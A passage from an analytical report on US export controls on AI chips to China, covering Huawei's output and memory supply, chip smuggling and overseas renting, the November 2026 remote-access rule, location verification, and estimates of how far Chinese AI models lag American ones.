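Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in the table, only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chips with foreign HBM provide more than 40% of the computing power. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, before the American control on HBM came into force, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. These purchases have therefore delayed the control's effect by about two years.

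Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage of HBM. The 950PR uses slower memory because it specialises in processing the user's text, a stage in which the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it fetches. Huawei reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for generating the reply, the stage where fast memory matters most.

Factory capacity for the dies matters less than it did. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC's advanced capacity would be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck. A rough calculation supports this. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm², and at a 35% yield about 50 of them work. Huawei would need about 60,000 wafers to make 1.5 million two-die chips, which is about one month of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026. The real yield is uncertain, and SMIC also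 has to serve phone makers and other AI chip designers. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC for similar generations. Still, SMIC's capacity exceeds Huawei's needs by enough that more wafers alone would not help Huawei much in 2026.

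Most of the Chinese HBM has to come from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of working memory. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses, put the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. To turn those wafers into usable HBM, CXMT has to stack several thin dies and connect them without spoiling any. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. If that is right, even an estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026.

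Prices support the same conclusion. In September, TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, before the chip went on sale. Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000 950DTs for one data centre, which would be half of Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2026.

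More memory would narrow the gap without closing it. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to nine times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Nvidia has this advantage per gigabyte because SMIC, without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, can fit only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC can. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028.

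### How far to trust the estimates

| Who made the estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Basis and interest |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 1 million, or 2 million in the high case | Public estimates, extrapolated; argues for the controls |
| Bloomberg's sources | Up to 1.6 million dies, or about 800,000 two-die chips | People familiar with Huawei's plans in 2025 |
| Wall Street Journal | 1.5 million chips | What Huawei expects to ship |
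| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | A model of memory supply; sells no chips |
| IDC | 572,000 chips in the first half | A market research firm's count of shipments in China |

The Bloomberg figure comes from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, and the Wall Street Journal's comes from Epoch AI. IDC's figure, reported in Baptista and Pan's Reuters article *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, is the only one in the table that counts chips already shipped. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of the year, over 60% more than in the first. That is possible, since the 950DT was not due until the last quarter, but 1.5 million looks optimistic.

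Earlier forecasts were often too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000, the number McGuire used as his high case. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies explains much of the difference. SemiAnalysis estimates that the company had built up more than 2.9 million of them, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Targets, however, can be too high. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aimed for half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but IDC's figures imply that it shipped about 100,000 in the first half.

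An error of this size would not change the conclusion about Nvidia's lead. If Huawei made three million chips in 2026 instead of 1.5 million, with the same mix of chips, its output would still be less than 8% of Nvidia's.

### What China would have had

McGuire says that China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If China had kept that share and bought the same mix of chips as other customers, it would be getting about 4.6 to 5.8 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia in 2026. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to China in the first half of the year, but didn't say which models. At that rate, the year's shipments would come to about 0.2 million H100 equivalents if all the chips are as slow as the H20, and 1.4 million if all are as fast as the H200. That leaves a shortfall of roughly three to five and a half million H100 equivalents a year, several times what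 Huawei makes.

This estimate is crude, but its order of magnitude is probably right. Chinese firms might have bought less without the controls, and the shortfall would also be smaller if IDC counted smuggled Blackwell chips. However, Huawei could have ordered its chips from TSMC without the controls, which would make the shortfall larger.

Sales of the H200 would have filled part of the gap. McGuire calculated that three million H200s, if Nvidia sold China that many in 2026, would provide more computing power than China could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. But the licences allowed fewer. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, so the ten approved companies could have bought about a million, close to the estimate Tang and Tran cited. A million H200s would still have provided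 more computing power than Huawei's entire output for the year.

In July Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). According to James, each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, and two anonymous sources said that 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission (Reuters, via CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

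The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The price CNA gives for an eight-chip H200 server implies that it cost about $300,000 a year earlier, so 600,000 chips would be worth over $20 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October and very little before that. It may not yet have booked chips that its customers can't import, but the 600,000 figure needs confirmation. If it is correct, Beijing is holding back about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year, and American controls did not cause that part of the shortage.

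### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang says that the controls forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. Nvidia wants that market back, but sales figures partly support him. IDC found that Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% in a year while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia's share fell to 34% and Huawei's rose to 28%, followed by Alibaba's chip unit with 7% and Cambricon with 5%. Huang has also said that Nvidia's share in China is zero, and Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, claims that Ascend now outsells Nvidia there. IDC's figures for the first half of the year support neither claim, but Xu spoke in October, and Huawei may have passed Nvidia by then.

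Chinese officials began pushing companies towards domestic chips after Washington restricted the H20 in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian account of Xu's remarks. IDC found that government agencies and telecoms companies were among the buyers of a category of chips that Chinese makers dominate. Beijing reportedly wants companies to reserve the H200s it lets in for training and to run their models on Chinese processors. This gives Huawei guaranteed customers, who pay for new designs and find faults in its software. Epoch AI thinks this cycle could eventually make the software competitive, though the cycle has barely started.

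But a larger share means less if the market is barely growing. IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments of AI chips in China rose only about 5% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Chinese makers mostly replaced Nvidia chips that no longer came, often with slower ones. Xu said that Huawei lacks the capacity to meet demand even within China. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that the three companies ordered more than three million workstation cards, which Nvidia is still allowed to sell to China, mostly to run AI models. Customers with enough Ascends would have little reason to place such orders. One source said that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10% of them.

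China's drive to make its own chips also predates the 2022 controls. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) notes that CXMT was founded in 2016 with government money. Huawei released the first version of its AI software in 2018. The controls may have made the effort more urgent, but it would have continued without them. CXMT's recent growth owes much to a worldwide memory boom, which raised its revenue more than sevenfold in a year and would have done so under any American policy.

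The objection is stronger against the controls on chips, which give Chinese chipmakers customers, than against the controls on tools, which limit what those chipmakers can produce. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Huawei plans to work around this by stacking one layer of circuits on another, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. Most of the tools for bonding two layers are not under export control. China's share of sales at the Dutch firm Besi, which makes some of these tools, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The controls have evidently pushed Chinese engineers towards techniques that the controls don't cover. Stacking more than two layers at a good yield is harder and would require some tools that are under export control.

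Selling more American chips might have slowed all this in 2022, when Chinese firms still preferred them and Beijing let the firms choose. It is less likely to work now. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the much faster H200, but a year later Beijing was still blocking large imports.

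## How do restricted chips and computing power still reach China?

Beijing can hold up licensed H200s at customs. Chinese firms also get American computing power by buying smuggled chips and by remotely renting chips in other countries. Neither source shows up in Nvidia's reported sales to China or in Huawei's output. Smuggling has been illegal throughout, but until November 2026 most of the industry thought renting was lawful.

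### Smuggling

An eight-chip server fits on a pallet, so the smuggler's main difficulty is paperwork. Nvidia's distributors won't knowingly ship a restricted server to China, so a front company places the order and names a permitted destination, such as an American warehouse or a data centre in Southeast Asia. The distributor's records then show a lawful sale. After delivery, an intermediary sends the server on to China with documents that describe it as ordinary computer parts. If the authorities put the front company on the Entity List, its owners can register another.

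In October 2025 Hao Global, a small Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Justice Department, they and others had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, and had received more than $50 million from China. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 at the time, so $160 million would buy a little over 4,000 chips at that price.

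In a Florida indictment announced a month later, the department accused four people of using a Tampa company, nominally a real estate agency, to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more shipments, totaling ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.

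An inspector who visits the data centre that supposedly bought the chips, counts the servers and reads their labels can still miss that the chips are gone. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes another American indictment, which alleges that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China.

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators find, and nobody knows what share of the deals becomes public, so estimates of the total vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion in Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20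 in April 2025. At the H200's price, that would be about 27,000 chips, or just over 100,000 a year at that rate, and fewer if many were the more expensive Blackwells.

If all 140,000 chips were as fast as an H100, they would provide about a sixth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's chips in 2026. That would be plenty for one or two developers, though it would not close the gap with the United States. Smuggled Nvidia chips also have mature software, which Huawei's lack, so they are probably more useful to a developer than their speed alone suggests.

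### Renting

Renting computing power abroad avoids most of this trouble. An engineer in Hangzhou can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, upload code and training data, and download the finished weights without any restricted chip entering China. The distance hardly matters for training, because the chips exchange their results inside the data centre.

In 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule left unclear whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it from a Malaysian owner. When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it also said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such services. Companies concluded that Chinese developers could legally rent chips they were not allowed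 to buy.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that a Chinese company's purchases of chips for its own foreign subsidiary needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was, but told bona fide operators of existing data centres that they did not have to stop ongoing activities. The guidance did not affect the rental business. By then Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

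Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access, in which Chinese firms rent computing power abroad, could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. To reach a third, rented computing power would have to grow much faster than computing power inside China. If the latter rose by half in 2027, the rented part would have to more than double. The 2027 forecast presumably assumes that renting stays legal. Even at the lower figure, chip sales to China, which the previous section used to estimate the effect of the controls, considerably overstate the shortage that Chinese developers face.

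Because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad, their use of restricted hardware doesn't prove smuggling. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Singh reports the claim at second hand and gives no evidence for it. Even if it is true, all four companies could have rented the chips in Southeast Asia, so one would have to know where the chips were to show a breach of the rules on shipments.

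### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because the US government considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS will review applications case by case and consider how well each country enforces its export controls and cooperates with American investigators. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, except for deals among preapproved companies.

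Recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement. Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage and leaves BIS with fewer operators to vet. The supplier has to report each month who received the chips, where they went, how many there were and their speed.

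Even with the exemption, American companies must follow the rule's other main provision, which applies to data centres everywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
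|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is low for training. Ten thousand chips of roughly the H100's speed could train the example model in the opening section in 17 days, while 758 of them would take about seven and a half months. A Chinese company could stay under the limit and still do useful research, but it would struggle to train a frontier model.

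Data centres and their suppliers do most of the work of enforcing the limit. A data centre must check whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers, and be able to give its supplier enough information about those checks. If it refuses to provide that information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping, so suppliers can no longer protect themselves by not asking.

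The operator has its own duties after the chips arrive. Suppose a Thai company lawfully buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses the banks as customers and offers the chips to Alibaba. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer of the chips, so the Thai company needs a licence even though the servers haven't moved. Renting to a Singaporean company that trains a model for Alibaba doesn't avoid the rule, because the restriction also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the restriction extends to a customer that only provides AI models to a Chinese company.

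Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies must have obtained a licence, not just applied for one, by 17 February 2027. An exclusion, which requires a notice to BIS, covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos a user sees next. That should help Chinese shopping and video companies with foreign customers, although the same chips can also train a language model.

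The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad, as Huawei did at TSMC through a shell company. Factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips. The new rule removes some ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is from China or several other groups of countries. The law firm Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some Israeli designers.

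### What the rule leaves open

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", so an operator may not know whether the February deadline applies to it. It is also unclear whether an operator has to add together what its Chinese customers rent. Ten customers with 100 H100s each would put it over the threshold if so, but otherwise each of them could rent 757 without crossing it.

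The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. This would help little with training, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites would probably make them linked. But the company could run a copy of a finished model at each site and send each user to a site with spare capacity. On this reading, the rule restricts training large models more than using them.

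The rule does not cover chips inside the United States. National Law Review explains that it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Malaysia. American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia, but inspection does not stop a Chinese developer from using the results of its computing there. Congress has considered controlling the rental service itself. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026.

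The most contentious point is BIS's new claim that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals when a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre. If BIS is right, companies that thought their business was lawful may have been breaking the law for three years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's account of past deployments "contestable". The objection seems fair, since BIS watched the business grow and told operators as recently as May that they need not stop. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 but has not delayed the new rule.

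How much computing power the rule will take away depends on how BIS handles licence applications. Because it reviews them case by case, BIS could refuse or approve nearly all of them, and the H20 and H200 decisions show how quickly the policy can change. Chinese AI companies tried to secure foreign capacity before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). An early sign of the rule's effect will be whether they can keep that capacity after February.

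Host governments could make evasion harder. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Electricity use is a good check on dummy servers because ten thousand working AI chips draw roughly as much power as a small town, while empty boxes draw none. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

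### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows why smuggling and renting are hard to tell apart from outside. The Tech Portal reports that it runs data centres in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, which would be roughly 100,000 chips. According to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), the company provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of also sending chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and nobody has proved the allegation in court.

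Both businesses would look the same in the trade figures, with billions of dollars' worth of chips going to Malaysia and money coming from China. To tell them apart, investigators have to find out where each chip is. The Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that officials had demanded in the summer of 2025 that Nvidia hand over its records of sales to Megaspeed, and had also checked Megaspeed itself. They said the Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. More than a year after the demand, the departments had announced no result.

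The government could have acted without a conviction, because BIS can put a company on the Entity List if it suspects the company poses a risk to national security. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was criticized for not listing Megaspeed. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said Lutnick's department had held back stricter controls, while Trump defended Lutnick, saying Lutnick had not wanted to damage relations with China. In an unusual note, the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. dpa-AFX saw the note as another sign of the dispute. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, during the controversy over Megaspeed.

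The affair does not show that Megaspeed broke the law. But BIS had reason to look closely at this one very large buyer for over a year, and it either could not establish where the chips were or did not act on what it found. BIS has yet to settle the case, and the November rule requires it to obtain far more information about many more companies.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a chip's maker or a government check where the chip is without sending an inspector. The simplest version relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. The server then measures how long the exchange took.

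Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. That range includes Kuala Lumpur but not mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Real signals are slower, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables rarely run straight. Smugglers can't exploit this, because they can delay a chip's reply to make it seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

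The test shows only the maximum distance between the chip and the server. A slow reply might come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Malaysia, so it is grounds for an inspection but not for an accusation. Near a border, even a fast reply may not show which country the chip is in. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a reply that reaches a server there in two milliseconds could come from either side of the border. A chip that is kept offline sends no reply at all. And if someone extracts the chip's secret key, a cheap computer in Malaysia can send replies in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

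Even a perfect location test would not show who is using the chip. A server in Malaysia would pass every time, even if a Chinese developer were renting it. Location verification therefore addresses only smuggling, and a government that also wants to stop renting needs the customer checks in the November rule.

Nvidia has built software of this kind, which customers can choose to install to monitor their own chips. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Optional software is of little use against smugglers, who won't install it, but the Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. The bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also required exporters to report evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. In early December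 2026 the bill was still awaiting passage with the rest of the annual defence package.

Chinese officials see such features as possible back doors, hidden access that would let an outsider spy on a chip or switch it off. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in that chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and that adding them would help hackers.

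A location check does not need a back door. The chip only has to sign a number, which gives the server no access to the customer's data and no way to stop the chip. But a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that the feature does only this, because Nvidia writes and updates the software that controls the chip. According to The Tech Portal, American authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments to catch smugglers, which makes official assurances less convincing. Publishing the design and letting outside researchers test it would answer some of these doubts, though it would probably persuade data centre operators in Malaysia, who need American licences anyway, more readily than it would Beijing.

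## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, which has weakened the effect of the controls, but they still have far less computing power than American developers. It is harder to say whether this has held back their models. A rough estimate of the delay that a chip shortage should cause is a useful starting point.

### How much delay should a shortage cause?

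Suppose the leading country has k times as much compute as the follower, and usable compute grows g-fold a year in both. The follower reaches the leader's present position once its own compute has grown k-fold. If that takes t years, then gᵗ = k, and so

t = ln k / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. With k = 10 and g = 5, the follower is about 1.4 years behind. Developers also find better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. If these triple the value of compute every year, g rises to 15 and the lag falls to about 10 months. All these numbers are illustrative.

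| Leader's advantage (k) | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 25 | 24 months | 14 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 20 months |

Each tenfold increase in the advantage adds the same number of months to the lag, so the lag grows slowly. A government that denied an otherwise equal rival nine-tenths of its chips would gain 10 to 17 months.

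The formula assumes that a model's quality depends only on compute, and that both countries use compute equally well and learn of every better algorithm at the same time. It also assumes that their compute grows at the same rate. If the follower's compute grew fourfold a year and the leader's fivefold, the lag would lengthen by nearly two months every year.

Copying shortens the lag because a follower can often go straight to a good idea, as DeepSeek did with R1, without repeating the leader's failed experiments. Distillation shortens it further.

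Developers need compute for research experiments and for serving customers, which tends to lengthen the lag and makes the advantage harder to measure. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training, the initial training on text, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 7% by late 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that the share for post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks, will rise from about 5% to 55% over the same period.

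Training estimates from Epoch AI allow a rough check. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation as Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released three months later, in November 2025. The formula would put Kimi 12 to 20 months behind, but on Epoch AI's measure of capability it was about seven months behind. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and more compute does not always mean a higher score, even among American models. xAI's Grok 4 took over seven times as much as GPT-5 but scored lower.

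### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it measures how long before that day the best American model last had about the same score as the best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

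Epoch AI measures the lag every day. The lag shrinks when a better Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day each day until the next one, so the average includes the wait between Chinese releases. The average is also less precise than it looks. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the uncertainty range for Kimi K2 Thinking spans about four points, or more than three months of progress.

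*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is close to a comparison of China with the United States. The average lag since January 2026 was four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. At its recent pace, the frontier would take nearly seven months to gain eight points. The two estimates differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that American developers had passed five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored almost eight points more than Kimi K2.6.

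Government testers have concentrated on cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking problems and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well on the short problems as the best American models of four months earlier, and got as far in the simulated attack as a model nearly seven months older. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. AISI did not adapt its methods to the open models, so its results may slightly understate their abilities. It also cautions that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and that nobody knew whether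 open models would make similar ones.

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and for a few days China's lag seemed almost gone. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. That put it just behind the two best American models, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). It also came first in a test where people judge code for web pages. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects put the lag at perhaps 3 to 5 months, down from the 6 to 9 that people had been debating.

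K3 did less well on harder tests. According to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI data, it solved about 39% of the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the leading American models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It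 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

The testers did not convert these results into a gap in months. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that the American models ran with their safeguards switched off, so customers would not get the same performance from them. They also note that K3's overall cyber score rests on a single test. Switching the safeguards off was the right choice for comparing what the two countries can build. The small number of tests is a more serious limitation.

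By the autumn, estimates of the American lead varied widely. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) had earlier reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's annual AI report. But in late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

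Percentage gaps are a poor measure because scores bunch together near the top of a test. DeepSeek's 81.1 on LiveBench was close to Anthropic's 83.4, but DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points. Artificial Analysis changed its method during the autumn, so the drop in its index scores from 57 to 47 doesn't show that Moonshot's models got worse. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the careful measurements made in 2026 show a lag of four to seven months, which is the most plausible range for the year, though the lag was probably longer in advanced mathematics and hacking.

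### What did Chinese developers do with fewer chips?

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer training a strong model with less computing power. It trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s over about two months in late 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a fragment of text), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight used per token, the training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a much weaker model.

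To cope with the H800's slower links, DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip for communicating with the others and arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to save time. The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run, and excludes salaries and earlier experiments.

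DeepSeek kept improving its models without making its training runs much larger. According to Epoch AI, the March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5, and an experimental successor, V3.2-Exp, scored 144.7 six months later with about 12% more training compute. That gain is slightly faster than the frontier's usual pace, and it shows that a developer short of chips can keep up for a while through better methods, including ones it borrows from others.

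Chip scarcity probably pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient, and some people conclude from this that the controls backfired. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers can use them on many more chips. V3 is also weak evidence about the stricter rule of October 2023, because DeepSeek trained it on a chip that Nvidia could sell to China until that rule took effect.

Chinese lab leaders describe the chip shortage as a handicap. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on the next generation. He put the chance that a Chinese company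 would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20%. Executives whose companies are behind have a motive to blame chips, but Lin's account is consistent with Qian's observation that compute shortages leave researchers in China less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to recruit from the United States.

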